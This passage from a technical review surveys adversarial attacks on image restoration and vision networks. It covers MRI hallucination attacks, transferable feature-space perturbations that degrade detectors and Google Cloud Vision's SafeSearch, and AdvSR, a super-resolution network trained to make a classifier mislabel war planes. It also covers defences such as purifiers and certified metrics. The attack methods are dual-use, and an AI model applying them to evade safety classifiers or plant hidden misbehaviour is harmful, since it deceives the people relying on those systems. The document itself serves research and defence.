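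A low-quality output does not guarantee robustness either. EDSR trains on pixel error alone, yet it strongly amplifies perturbations. U-Net and VarNet, two deterministic networks that reconstruct magnetic resonance images (MRI) from incomplete measurements, are further examples. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) made both networks insert a short white line into the scan by changing the input too slightly to see. For brain scans, U-Net's reconstructions from clean and attacked inputs had an average SSIM of 0.68, although the inputs themselves had an SSIM of practically 1. VarNet's average was 0.98, partly because the line covers so little of the image. The paper also notes that studies disagree on whether such networks are less stable than classical methods.

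Excessive accuracy is a known cause of instability in these tasks. If two different originals produce almost the same measurement and a network reconstructs both correctly, its output must change sharply in response to a tiny difference in input. A less accurate network can avoid this, but any deterministic network still faces a trade-off between sensitivity and joint perceptual quality.

### Random restoration in practice

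The theorem does not cover stochastic estimators. Ohayon and colleagues measure their sensitivity by how far the whole distribution of outputs moves when the input changes. In the Gaussian example, changing $y$ by 0.1 moves the average output of $Y/2+W$ by 0.05 and leaves the spread unchanged, so the random estimator is exactly as robust as the blurry least-squares estimate. Fixing the random number, as in $Y/2+0.3$, gives a function with the same low sensitivity. The theorem doesn't force this function to be more sensitive, because the variety in outputs comes from using different random numbers, not from small differences between inputs.

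This advantage depends on the posterior changing little when the input changes slightly. That seems plausible for most photographs, but nobody has proved it for natural images. *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* (2025) is part of the mathematical literature on the general problem.

A network must also learn to use its random input. Ohayon and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture to fill in the upper three quarters of a face. Two received random numbers and two did not, and one network in each pair was trained with a penalty on sensitivity. In the table, variation is the average standard deviation of a pixel over 32 outputs for the same input. The last column compares clean and attacked outputs, so a higher value means a more robust network.

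| Network | FID (lower is better) | Recall | Variation | PSNR under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 14.4 | 0.38 | 0 | 3.5 dB |
| Deterministic with penalty | 39.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 23.7 dB |
| Random | 14.1 | 0.39 | 0.007 | 6.9 dB |
| Random with penalty | 19.3 | 0.27 | 0.105 | 26.2 dB |

Without the penalty, the random network's output barely depended on its random numbers, and the network was nearly as fragile as the deterministic one. With the penalty, the output depended on them more, and the network became robust while losing much less quality than its deterministic counterpart, though its recall still fell by almost a third. The attack took only five steps, so a stronger one might reveal more weaknesses. In super-resolution, the gap in FID between the robust deterministic network and the others widened from ×4 to ×16, as expected, since a smaller input leaves more originals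 possible.

Ohayon and colleagues also attacked SRFlow, an existing random super-resolution network with image quality similar to ESRGAN's. It was far more robust than ESRGAN and about as robust as EDSR. SRFlow differs from ESRGAN in many ways besides its randomness, so this comparison shows only that a network can have both good perceptual quality and moderate robustness.

Most recent work on realistic restoration uses diffusion models. *Harnessing Diffusion-Yielded Score Priors for Image Restoration* (2025) describes GAN-based methods as having lost ground to them. The theorem would not apply to a diffusion model that drew exactly from the posterior, but real ones only approximate it. *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) proves a stability bound for one widely used approximation. The bound can become very large when the measurement contains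 outliers, so it does not guarantee stability against them.

The closest direct test comes from MRI. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, computed perturbations on an ordinary reconstruction network and applied them to a diffusion model. A perturbation of one per cent of the signal's strength distorted the grey matter in the reconstructed brain. Stronger ones left grainy noise that clinicians might not recognise as an error. Since the perturbations came from another network, a white-box attack on the diffusion model could well do more damage.

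Randomness therefore didn't protect the reconstructions in this case, but the result doesn't contradict the theory. The diffusion model tested inserts the perturbed measurements into the image at every step, and its many steps may amplify errors that an exact sampler would not make. Han and colleagues also don't report how much the reconstructions vary from run to run without an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the perturbation caused.

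For photographs, the evidence is only indirect. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses diffusion-based super-resolution to help defend image classifiers. It argues that earlier super-resolution methods can carry a perturbation into the enlarged image because they modify the original pixels, and that diffusion-based methods better isolate the enlarged image from the perturbation. But those perturbations targeted a classifier, and one computed against the diffusion model itself might survive. Attacks on image editing suggest that diffusion models may not isolate their output so well. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) describes PhotoGuard, which perturbs a picture so that Stable Diffusion's encoder, which runs before any random denoising, represents it like a plain grey image.

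Making restoration faster may also bring back the original problem. In 2025, diffusion-based restoration could take about 20 seconds for a 1080p image. *GramSR* (2026), one of several attempts to do the work in a single pass, also revives an idea from style transfer by training the network to match texture through Gram matrices. *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2026) trains its one-step model partly with a GAN loss. A one-step model that uses no random numbers when it runs is a deterministic estimator, so the theorem applies to it in full. A model that does use them may still learn to ignore them, as the face-filling network did when it had no penalty on sensitivity.

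## How perturbations carry over to other vision tasks

Most of the attacks described so far used the target network or another network for the same task. An attacker can also use the perceptual loss alone to search for a perturbation that changes a public network's features as much as possible. If other vision systems rely on similar features, the same perturbation should disturb them too, even if the attacker doesn't know which task they perform.

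### The feature distance as an attack

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, built such an attack from VGG-16. If $\phi_k(x)$ stands for the activations of the layer conv3.3 (the third convolution of the third block), their attack solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x)\|_2$$

This distance is essentially the feature reconstruction loss of Johnson and colleagues, but the attacker increases it instead of reducing it. The attack follows the iterated procedure of Kurakin and colleagues but replaces the classifier's cost with this distance. It starts from a noisy copy of the image and runs for up to 100 steps. Each step moves every pixel value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clips any value that has moved too far.

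The attacker needs no label for the image. The idea came from a test in which Naseer and colleagues ran the ordinary iterated attack on one classifier and tried the perturbed images on another. With more steps, the second classifier made fewer errors, and the feature distance between the clean and perturbed images shrank. This suggested that the attack was overfitting to the first classifier's decision, and that a large feature distance helps a perturbation transfer.

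Naseer and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG-16, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on other classifiers. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 photographs that each classifier still labelled correctly. DIM is an iterated attack that uses momentum and randomly resizes the image before computing the gradient. The last two networks had undergone a variant of adversarial training that uses perturbations computed on several other networks.

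| Target network | No attack | One-step | Iterated | DIM | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 | 30.1 | 69.4 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7 | 34.0 | 75.3 | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1 | 36.6 | 79.5 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0 | 42.2 | 87.2 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| VGG-19 | 85.5 | 9.1 | 18.3 | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 90.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 |
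| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 96.9 | 72.8 | 91.5 | 56.3 | 75.3 |

The feature attack was the strongest against four of the five ordinary networks. Against the two adversarially trained ones, it was about 20 percentage points weaker than DIM, although Naseer and colleagues describe DIM as just "slightly better". On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it barely lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues, from 87.6 to 87.0 per cent. It was also weaker there than an iterated attack with momentum when transferred to an ordinary ResNet, which kept 24.0 per cent accuracy under the feature attack and 16.6 per cent under the momentum attack.

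### Combining features and labels

In *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2018) kept the classifier's loss and added two terms. The first is the feature distance, summed over many layers. Before measuring it, they took the square root of each activation's magnitude and kept its sign, so that a few large activations wouldn't dominate the sum. The second term favours perturbations in which neighbouring pixels change in the same direction. They reasoned that convolutions average out very fine patterns, so a smoother perturbation is more likely to survive the layers of an unfamiliar network.

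The additions made perturbations computed on Inception-v3 much more effective against Inception-v4. With a budget of 16/255, the plain iterated attack reduced Inception-v4's accuracy to 67.7 per cent, while the extended attack reduced it to 22.1 per cent. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 94.6 per cent, so the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation and not just its size.

When Zhou and colleagues used VGG-16 as the source, adding the feature-distance and smoothness terms to the iterated attack did not consistently improve it against ordinary networks. Inception-v3's accuracy was 24.2 per cent under the plain attack and 23.9 per cent under the extended one. The added terms did help against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, lowering its accuracy from 57.3 to 38.8 per cent. This may be due to the smoothness term, which helped against every adversarially trained target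 in tests with Inception-v3 as the source, even without the feature distance.

The 24.2 per cent is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the iterated attack from VGG-16 left Inception-v3 with 69.4 per cent, since both papers used a budget of 16/255 and images from the same 2017 competition. The most likely cause is the step size. Naseer and colleagues ran the iterated attack for ten steps of 1.6, so a pixel value reached the limit only if its gradient never changed sign. Their own attack used steps of 16, which keep many more values at or near the limit. Part of its advantage may therefore come from using more of the budget and running for longer, rather than from the feature distance.

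### Object detection and segmentation

Naseer and colleagues also tested their perturbations on object detection and segmentation networks. The detector, RetinaNet, draws a box around each object and labels it. The segmentation network, SegNet-Basic, assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of a street scene. The table gives RetinaNet's mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses objects, mislabels them or detects objects that aren't there. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. For SegNet-Basic, the table gives the percentage of pixels labelled correctly.

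| Condition | RetinaNet (mAP) | SegNet-Basic (pixels correct) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.8 | 79.7% |
| Budget 8/255 | 22.8 | 52.5% |
| Budget 16/255 | 5.2 | 32.6% |
| Budget 16/255, JPEG at quality 50 | 4.3 | 33.2% |
| Budget 16/255, strong smoothing | 9.6 | 34.6% |

The attack made the detector almost useless at the larger budget, although the attacker had used only a classifier. Simple filters hardly helped. The strong smoothing in the last row, which removes small local variations, would also have reduced RetinaNet's score on clean images to 42.8. The same filter was more effective against the feature attack when the target was a classifier, raising Inception-v3's accuracy from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. With the filter applied, DIM was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 15.8 per cent.

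Neither test compares the attack with another attack or with random noise of the same size. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, random noise lowered classifiers' accuracy by only a few percentage points, and a detector is unlikely to be so much more sensitive that noise would explain a fall from 53.8 to 5.2. But without another attack for comparison, we can't tell whether perturbations made with the feature distance transfer between tasks better than those made with a classifier's own loss.

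Perturbations could plausibly transfer to detection and segmentation because developers usually build these systems from a classifier trained on ImageNet. They add new layers for the task and continue training on images for it. The classifier's early layers still respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and all the later layers depend on them. A perturbation that disturbs these early features therefore also corrupts the information that reaches the new layers.

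But RetinaNet generally uses a ResNet backbone and contains no copy of VGG, so shared weights can't explain the result. The two networks must have learned similar features from similar photographs. A shared backbone isn't always enough for perturbations to carry over, either. In the style-transfer system CAST, further training of the VGG-19 encoder removed most of the effect of perturbations computed on the original weights, although these perturbations had only half the budget.

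### Dispersion reduction

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, started from an analogy with a photograph's contrast. People can't recognise objects in a picture with no contrast, so a network should be unable to recognise them if its feature map becomes flat. Instead of maximising the distance from the clean features, they minimise the standard deviation of the activations in one layer:

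$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{Std}\big(\phi_k(x')\big)$$

They support this with a simplified model in which a later layer computes a score $y=\sum_i w_ia_i$ from the activations $a_i$. Flattening the activations by a fraction $t$ moves each one towards their mean $\bar a$, so that $a_i'=a_i-t(a_i-\bar a)$. The score then changes by

$$\Delta y=-t\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a)=-t\,n\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)$$

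where $n$ is the number of activations. A high score usually means that large activations coincide with large weights, in which case the covariance is positive and the score falls. For example, take activations of 6, 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 2, 0, −1 and 0. The score is 11. Halving the spread gives activations of 4.5, 2.5, 2 and 3 and lowers the score to 7. The argument holds whether the score stands for a dog, a letter or a kerb, so the attacker doesn't have to know the task. It is only a sketch of what happens in a real network, where many nonlinear layers follow and a perturbation can flatten the activations only in part.

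Lu and colleagues found that attacking the middle layers of VGG-16 did the most damage, and they also chose conv3.3. The perturbation budget limits how far the attack can reduce the spread of activations in the early layers, and the spread in the late layers is already small.

They tested five object detectors on images from two datasets, with perturbations from three classifiers and a budget of 16/255. This comparison was fairer than the earlier ones because they ran the rival attacks both with the usual settings and with their own 100 steps of size 4. The longer runs with larger steps made the rivals considerably stronger. The next table gives the average mAP under attack over all five detectors and both datasets, calculated from the published scores for the runs with equal settings. PGD is the standard iterated attack, and TI-DIM is a version of DIM that also averages the gradient over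 shifted copies of the image.

| Attack | From VGG-16 | From ResNet-152 | From Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5 | 19.6 | 29.0 |
| PGD with momentum | 11.8 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| TI-DIM | 11.9 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
| Dispersion reduction | 9.8 | 11.1 | 17.5 |

Dispersion reduction was the strongest attack from every source model, but not by much. Lu and colleagues report an overall average of 12.8 for their method and 16.7 for the best rival, TI-DIM. But 16.7 is the average over TI-DIM's two settings, and with equal settings it falls to 14.7, which halves the gap. For segmentation, using equal settings shrinks the gap to the best rival from 5.9 to 3.3 points. The choice of source model mattered more than the choice of attack, since plain PGD from VGG-16 did more damage than dispersion reduction from Inception-v3.

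The detectors also differed a great deal. On COCO, the larger dataset, Faster R-CNN, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, scored 2.5 under perturbations from VGG-16. YOLOv3, which has a custom backbone called DarkNet, still scored 19.8, and PGD with momentum lowered its score slightly further, to 19.0. A system with an unusual backbone may be somewhat harder to attack with perturbations made on another network.

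### Commercial services

Lu and colleagues then attacked four Google Cloud Vision services, whose models they couldn't inspect. For each service, they perturbed 100 images and measured how often its output still agreed with its output for the clean image. The exception was SafeSearch, which flags sexual content and which they scored on pornographic pictures.

| Perturbations from VGG-16 | Labels | Object detection (mAP) | SafeSearch | Words read correctly |
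|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated with momentum | 41% | 42.6 | 62% | 15.9% |
| DIM | 39% | 36.5 | 57% | 16.1% |
| Dispersion reduction | 23% | 32.9 | 35% | 4.1% |

With only 100 images, a figure such as 35 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The differences for labels and SafeSearch are still large enough to be meaningful. However, the comparison again favours the new method, because DIM ran for its usual 20 steps and longer runs had made it much stronger in the tests on detectors. There was no test with random noise. The result for text is the most surprising, because reading words has little in common with sorting photographs into ImageNet classes. A perturbation that makes edges harder to detect would explain it better than one that exploits patterns peculiar to dogs or cars.

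These results describe the services in 2019. Newer systems often use encoders trained on captions or unlabelled images instead of class labels. Training without class labels does not guarantee protection, since the similarity metric PIM, which learned from unlabelled video frames, was about as vulnerable to perturbations generated using LPIPS as another version of LPIPS was.

### Good sources and easy targets

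VGG was usually the best source of perturbations in these experiments, although some from ResNet-152 did slightly more damage to Google's services. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, a 2020 paper by several of the researchers behind the 2018 attack, found that perturbations from VGG transferred better than those from AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the other two networks used in LPIPS. The paper also compared a standard VGG-16, a standard ResNet-50 and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Nakano had used for style transfer. Perturbations from the VGG-16 transferred better to Inception-ResNet-v2 than those from the standard ResNet-50, and adversarial training made the ResNet-50 a better source.

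This seems to conflict with Nakano's hypothesis that VGG captures few non-robust features. If perturbations transfer through shared non-robust features, a network that captures few of them should produce perturbations that transfer poorly. But Nakano's evidence was that VGG learned little from images with ResNet-50's non-robust features, which doesn't measure how much damage VGG's own perturbations do elsewhere.

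The two properties need separate measurements. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, describe one suitable measure, which Liang and colleagues had proposed in 2021:

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\ell\big(f_t(x),\,f_t(x+\delta_s)\big)}{\ell\big(f_t(x),\,f_t(x+\delta_t)\big)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the target network, $\delta_s$ is a perturbation computed on the source, $\delta_t$ is one computed on the target, and $\ell$ measures the change in output. Dividing by the damage from the white-box attack corrects for targets that are fragile under any attack. A value near 1 means the source is almost as useful to the attacker as the target's own parameters.

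The tests by Naseer and colleagues allow a rough version of this calculation, with the loss of accuracy in place of $\ell$. Under the iterated attack with momentum, perturbations computed on Inception-v3 itself reduced its accuracy from 95.3 per cent to zero. Perturbations from VGG-16 reduced it to 16.9 per cent, a ratio of 0.82, and those from ResNet-152 reduced it to 43.5 per cent, a ratio of 0.54. VGG is therefore the better source for this target. Perturbations from ResNet-152 left VGG-19 with 55 per cent of its normal accuracy and Inception-v3 with 46 per cent, so VGG isn't an especially easy target itself. Perturbations from VGG-16 left ResNet-152 with only 26 per cent of its normal accuracy.

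The likely explanation is that VGG's middle layers respond mainly to patterns that other networks also use. An attacker must then change those shared patterns to alter VGG's features, which harms other networks too. An attack on a standard ResNet can instead change patterns that matter only to that ResNet. Adversarial training removes many of these patterns, leaving the attacker with more widely shared ones. This fits the appearance of perturbations from the adversarially trained ResNet, which look like fragments of another picture painted into the photograph and are probably easier for people to notice.

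Super-resolution networks show the same separation, since ESRGAN was a very easy target but not an especially good source.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that VGG also succeeds because its gradients are several orders of magnitude larger than those of deeper networks. Gradient size could matter when an attack sums several loss terms, because the term with the largest gradient dominates. An attack with a single term uses only the sign of the gradient, so size can't matter much there unless the deeper network's gradients are so small that rounding errors affect their signs.

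### Attacks through super-resolution

A computer often examines an enlarged picture before any person does. A traffic camera might enlarge a distant vehicle so that a classifier can identify it. If $f$ is the super-resolution network and $c$ the classifier, the whole system computes $c(f(x))$, and an attacker can optimise a perturbation of the small image against the final result:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;J\big(c(f(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

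where $J$ is the classifier's cost and $y$ the correct label. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through the super-resolution network. *When Deep Fool Meets Deep Prior* (2018) introduced attacks of this kind on three later tasks: style transfer, classification and image captioning. Ohayon and colleagues used the same approach when they perturbed small photographs of faces so that a classifier would label the enlarged ones as female.

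Such an attack only has to make the next model produce a wrong output, so the enlarged picture can look normal, whereas the attack by Choi and colleagues is designed to make that picture look as different as possible. The super-resolution network may strengthen an attack on the next model, since EDSR can amplify a perturbation about 16 times when the perturbation is designed for that network.

### Super-resolution as a defence

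Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using EDSR to defend a classifier instead. They assume that perturbed images lie slightly outside the set of natural photographs and that a super-resolution network, which has learned to produce natural detail, will move them back. Their defence first removes weak fine detail with a wavelet filter, which splits the image into patterns of different sizes and reduces the weakest ones. EDSR then doubles the image's width and height, and the unchanged classifier receives the result.

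They tested it on 5,000 photographs that the classifier normally labels correctly. The table shows the percentage that Inception-v3 labelled correctly. All the perturbations target the classifier without the defence.

| Perturbation | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97.0 |
| One-step, budget 10/255 | 30.5 | 79.7 |
| Iterated, budget 16/255 | 11.4 | 96.2 |
| Iterated with random resizing, budget 16/255 | 1.4 | 67.9 |
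| The same with momentum, budget 16/255 | 0.6 | 31.7 |

The defence removed ordinary iterated perturbations almost completely. It worked much less well against those computed with random resizing, which are already designed to work despite changes of scale. On another set of 1,000 images, the wavelet filter made little difference except in the test with random resizing but no momentum, where it raised accuracy from 48.9 to 63.8 per cent. Accuracy on the clean versions of these images fell from 95.9 to 90.9 per cent.

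To support their explanation, Mustafa and colleagues trained a detector to tell clean images from perturbed ones. It was right 99.6 per cent of the time and classed about 91 per cent of the defended images as clean, which shows that most of them no longer contained a recognisable perturbation. The result is weaker evidence that they had become natural photographs, because the detector had learned only to separate clean images from attacked ones, none of them enlarged.

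EDSR can remove one perturbation and amplify another because they have different targets. A perturbation designed to fool a classifier has no special effect on EDSR, and enlarging the image disturbs the perturbation's exact alignment with the pixels. An attacker who knows of the defence can compute the gradient through EDSR, as in the attacks on later tasks. Mustafa and colleagues expected the wavelet filter to prevent this, since they regard it as non-differentiable. But Naseer and colleagues point out that an attacker can compute the gradient as if such a step left the image unchanged. This approximation should be good for a filter that changes the image only slightly.

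The super-resolution defence was weak even against attacks that did not account for it. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* retested it by using it to protect an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2. Perturbations computed jointly on four other classifiers with TI-DIM succeeded in 84.9 per cent of cases, the highest rate among the eight defences compared. Perturbations computed on ResNet-152 alone succeeded in 63.9 per cent. A similar attack on the same classifier without any defence succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases, so super-resolution may have made the classifier more vulnerable, if the two tests used the same settings.

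### A purifier trained with a perceptual loss

The same paper offers a replacement, the Neural Representation Purifier, a transformation network that outputs a cleaned image of the same size. Its training resembles the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with the feature distance in place of a classifier's loss. An attack perturbs a photograph to move its VGG features as far as possible from the originals, and the purifier learns to reverse this shift using a feature loss, a pixel loss and a GAN loss. Training requires no labels, and 25,000 photographs were enough. Without the feature loss, the purifier didn't learn to restore images properly.

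The purifier reduced the attack's success rate against super-resolution from 84.9 to 31.9 per cent. It also protected Mask R-CNN, an object detector that was not used to train the purifier. A strong transferred attack at 16/255 had reduced the detector's mAP from 59.9 to 8.1, and the purifier raised it to 50.3. On clean images, the purifier lowered mAP from 59.9 to 54.4.

Two tests of the purifier assumed an attacker who knows about it. In the first, the attacker trains a similar purifier and computes perturbations through it. Perturbations from ResNet-152 then misled Inception-ResNet-v2 in 19.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.2 per cent when neither side used a purifier. In the second, the attacker has the actual purifier, which adds random noise to each image before cleaning it. A ResNet-152 classifier kept an accuracy of 63 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent for an adversarially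 trained classifier.

The second test is less demanding than it sounds because the attack had only ten steps and had to produce a particular, randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label. The attack also used an approximate gradient for the purifier. Since the purifier is an ordinary neural network, an attacker could compute the exact gradient and average it over many samples of the noise, as Kettunen and colleagues did when they attacked E-LPIPS. The purifier is clearly better than super-resolution against transferred perturbations, but it is uncertain how well it would resist a determined white-box attacker.

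### Harmful behaviour in the network itself

An attacker who supplies the super-resolution network needs no access to the images at all. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, published in 2026, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained networks to enlarge pictures normally while causing a classifier to mistake war planes for tractor trailers. They call the method AdvSR. Its loss has two parts:

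$$L=L_{class}+\lambda\big(\|x-\hat x\|_1+0.01\,L_{VGG}\big)$$

The first part, $L_{class}$, is the classifier's ordinary loss, except that every picture of a war plane has the label "tractor trailer". The rest keeps the enlarged image $\hat x$ close to the true image $x$ in its pixels and VGG features, so the perceptual loss helps hide the attack. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between misleading the classifier and preserving the picture.

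The researchers fine-tuned the classifier, YOLOv11, on either 5 or 20 classes of images, nearly all of them vehicles. They started from existing ×2 enlargement networks, namely EDSR, SwinIR and SRCNN, a classical convolutional network, and trained each one further with and without the harmful objective. The table shows how many war planes the classifier mislabeled and how much the harmful training changed the PSNR.

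| Network | 5 classes: labelled tractor trailer | 5 classes: PSNR change | 20 classes: labelled tractor trailer | 20 classes: any wrong label | 20 classes: PSNR change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 82% | −0.60 dB | 24% | 40% | −2.68 dB |
| EDSR | 68% | −1.19 dB | 14% | 34% | −6.52 dB |
| SwinIR | 80% | +0.25 dB | 26% | 60% | −5.48 dB |

With networks that had not undergone the harmful training, the classifier labelled 4 per cent of war planes as tractor trailers when there were 5 classes and none when there were 20. With 5 classes, the attack on SwinIR barely changed the usual measures. The LPIPS distance between its output and the true images rose only from 0.12 to 0.14, and the classifier still labelled 98 per cent of the other images correctly. A buyer who checked only image quality and average accuracy would probably accept the network, but checking each class separately would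 reveal the problem.

The attack was no longer hidden with 20 classes. SwinIR's SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.48, and its images had artefacts and false colours. The researchers suspect that either a classifier with more classes is harder to mislead or the two parts of the loss are harder to balance when war planes make up a smaller share of the training images. They had reduced the weight on image quality to compensate for that smaller share, which may have contributed to the damage.

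The experiments involved one pair of classes and one type of classifier, which the attacker could use during training. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect transfers to other classifiers, which a buyer might use. The researchers also didn't test defences such as training the network further on clean images. A filter in front of the super-resolution network would help little, because the input contains no perturbation to remove.

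## Similarity metrics built from robust feature extractors

E-LPIPS keeps the features of a standard classifier and averages the distance over random transformations of the images. Three later metrics instead change how they weight or compute features, to make them less sensitive to small perturbations. Their robustness to strong attacks varies widely.

### Retraining the weights of LPIPS

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the last step in building LPIPS, when the channel weights are fitted to human judgements. Each training example has a reference image $x$, two distorted copies $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the share $h$ of people who preferred one of the copies. An attack perturbs $x_0$ to make the predicted preference as wrong as possible, and the weights $w$ then adapt to the perturbed copy:

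$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell_{ce}\big[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\big]$$

Here $d_w$ is the LPIPS distance and $g_\theta$ is the small network that predicts the human choice from two distances. The cross-entropy $\ell_{ce}$ is large when the prediction and the human choice disagree. The AlexNet features stay fixed, so this training can only reduce the influence of channels that are easy to disturb.

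The table shows 2AFC scores on BAPPS, Zhang and colleagues' dataset of judgements. Each score is an average over the dataset's six kinds of distortion, calculated from the published results, with the attack on $x_0$. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value, while an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

| Metric | Clean | Attacked, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Attacked, ℓ2 1.0 |
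|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| R-LPIPS, trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 69.2% | 62.4% | 67.0% |
| R-LPIPS, trained on ℓ2 attacks | 69.8% | 61.3% | 67.3% |

The training barely lowered scores on clean images, but it recovered at most 2.5 points under the ℓ∞ attack. The attack also seems to have been weak. An attack that reversed every decision would have lowered the LPIPS score from 69.8 to 30.2 per cent. With half this perturbation budget, Ghildyal and Liu reversed 78 per cent of the rankings that LPIPS with AlexNet had got right, even though they used only triplets on which all the judges had agreed.

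A second test in *R-LPIPS* perturbed ImageNet photographs by up to 13/255 to maximize their LPIPS distance from the originals. Nearly all reached a distance above 0.5, which earlier work had taken as the point where people notice a difference. The R-LPIPS distances stayed well below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because multiplying all of a metric's weights by a constant changes every distance without changing any ranking, so a distance of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in both metrics. Dividing by the average distance between unrelated photographs, as Kettunen and colleagues did, would have made the two metrics' distances comparable.

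### LipSim and its certificate

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, since a stronger attack than the one used in training may still succeed. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a metric with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can reverse a given judgement. The same group had developed R-LPIPS a few months earlier.

Their starting point was DreamSim, a 2023 metric that joins the outputs of three image encoders into one vector, called an embedding. One encoder, DINO, learned from unlabelled images, and the other two, CLIP and OpenCLIP, learned from images with captions. DreamSim was fine-tuned on NIGHTS, a set of 2AFC judgements about synthetic images. BAPPS contains patches with different kinds of damage, whereas the images in NIGHTS differ in properties such as pose, perspective, shape and the number of objects. DreamSim matched human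 judgements on 96.2 per cent of the NIGHTS test. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduced this to 46.3 per cent, and one with a budget of 2.0 to 0.9 per cent.

The certificate requires a feature extractor $f$ with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that a change to the image can never move the embedding by more than its own size:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

DreamSim's encoders have no such limit, so Ghazanfari and colleagues used distillation, training a new network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings of ImageNet photographs. None of the network's 27 layers can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. A final step shortens every embedding longer than 1 to length 1, which also never increases a distance. An embedding shorter than 1 would break the proof, so the network adds a constant vector before the final step and gives no judgement if the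 embedding is still too short, which never happened on NIGHTS.

The distance between two images is $d(x,y)=1-f(x)\cdot f(y)$. Suppose the metric correctly judges $x_1$ to be closer to the reference $x$ than $x_0$ is. The margin of this decision is

$$M=d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)=f(x)\cdot\big(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\big)$$

If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the reference, only the first factor changes. The new margin is

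$$M'=M+\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\cdot\big(f(x_1)-f(x_0)\big)\;\ge\;M-\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2$$

because a product of two vectors can't be more negative than minus the product of their lengths, and the first vector is at most as long as $\delta$. The judgement therefore stands for every perturbation smaller than

$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(x_1)-f(x_0)\|_2}$$

For example, suppose the two copies are at distances of 0.30 and 0.22 from the reference, and their embeddings are 0.4 apart. The margin is 0.08 and the certified radius is 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, or 51/255. Geometrically, $R$ is the distance from the reference's embedding to the plane halfway between the other two embeddings. An older bound for classifiers in general would divide the margin by 2 and certify a radius of only 0.04.

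After distillation, Ghazanfari and colleagues fine-tuned the network on NIGHTS with a loss that penalises any correct decision whose margin is below a chosen target. The next table gives the percentage of NIGHTS judgements that were correct and the percentage that were both correct and certified at each of three ℓ2 radii.

| Target margin | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
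| 0.2 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 83.3 | 65.4 | 43.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 66.4 | 44.9 | 23.5 |

LipSim's clean accuracy is 11 to 13 points lower than DreamSim's, and its certified radii are very small. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly, alters each value by less than a tenth of a grey level. Changing every value by 4/255 would be an ℓ2 change about 43 times as large. In BAPPS, the two copies in a triplet are often almost equally far from the reference. The LipSim version with a target margin of 0.4 judged 74.3 per cent of the triplets correctly, but the certificate covered only 31.7 per cent at the smallest radius.

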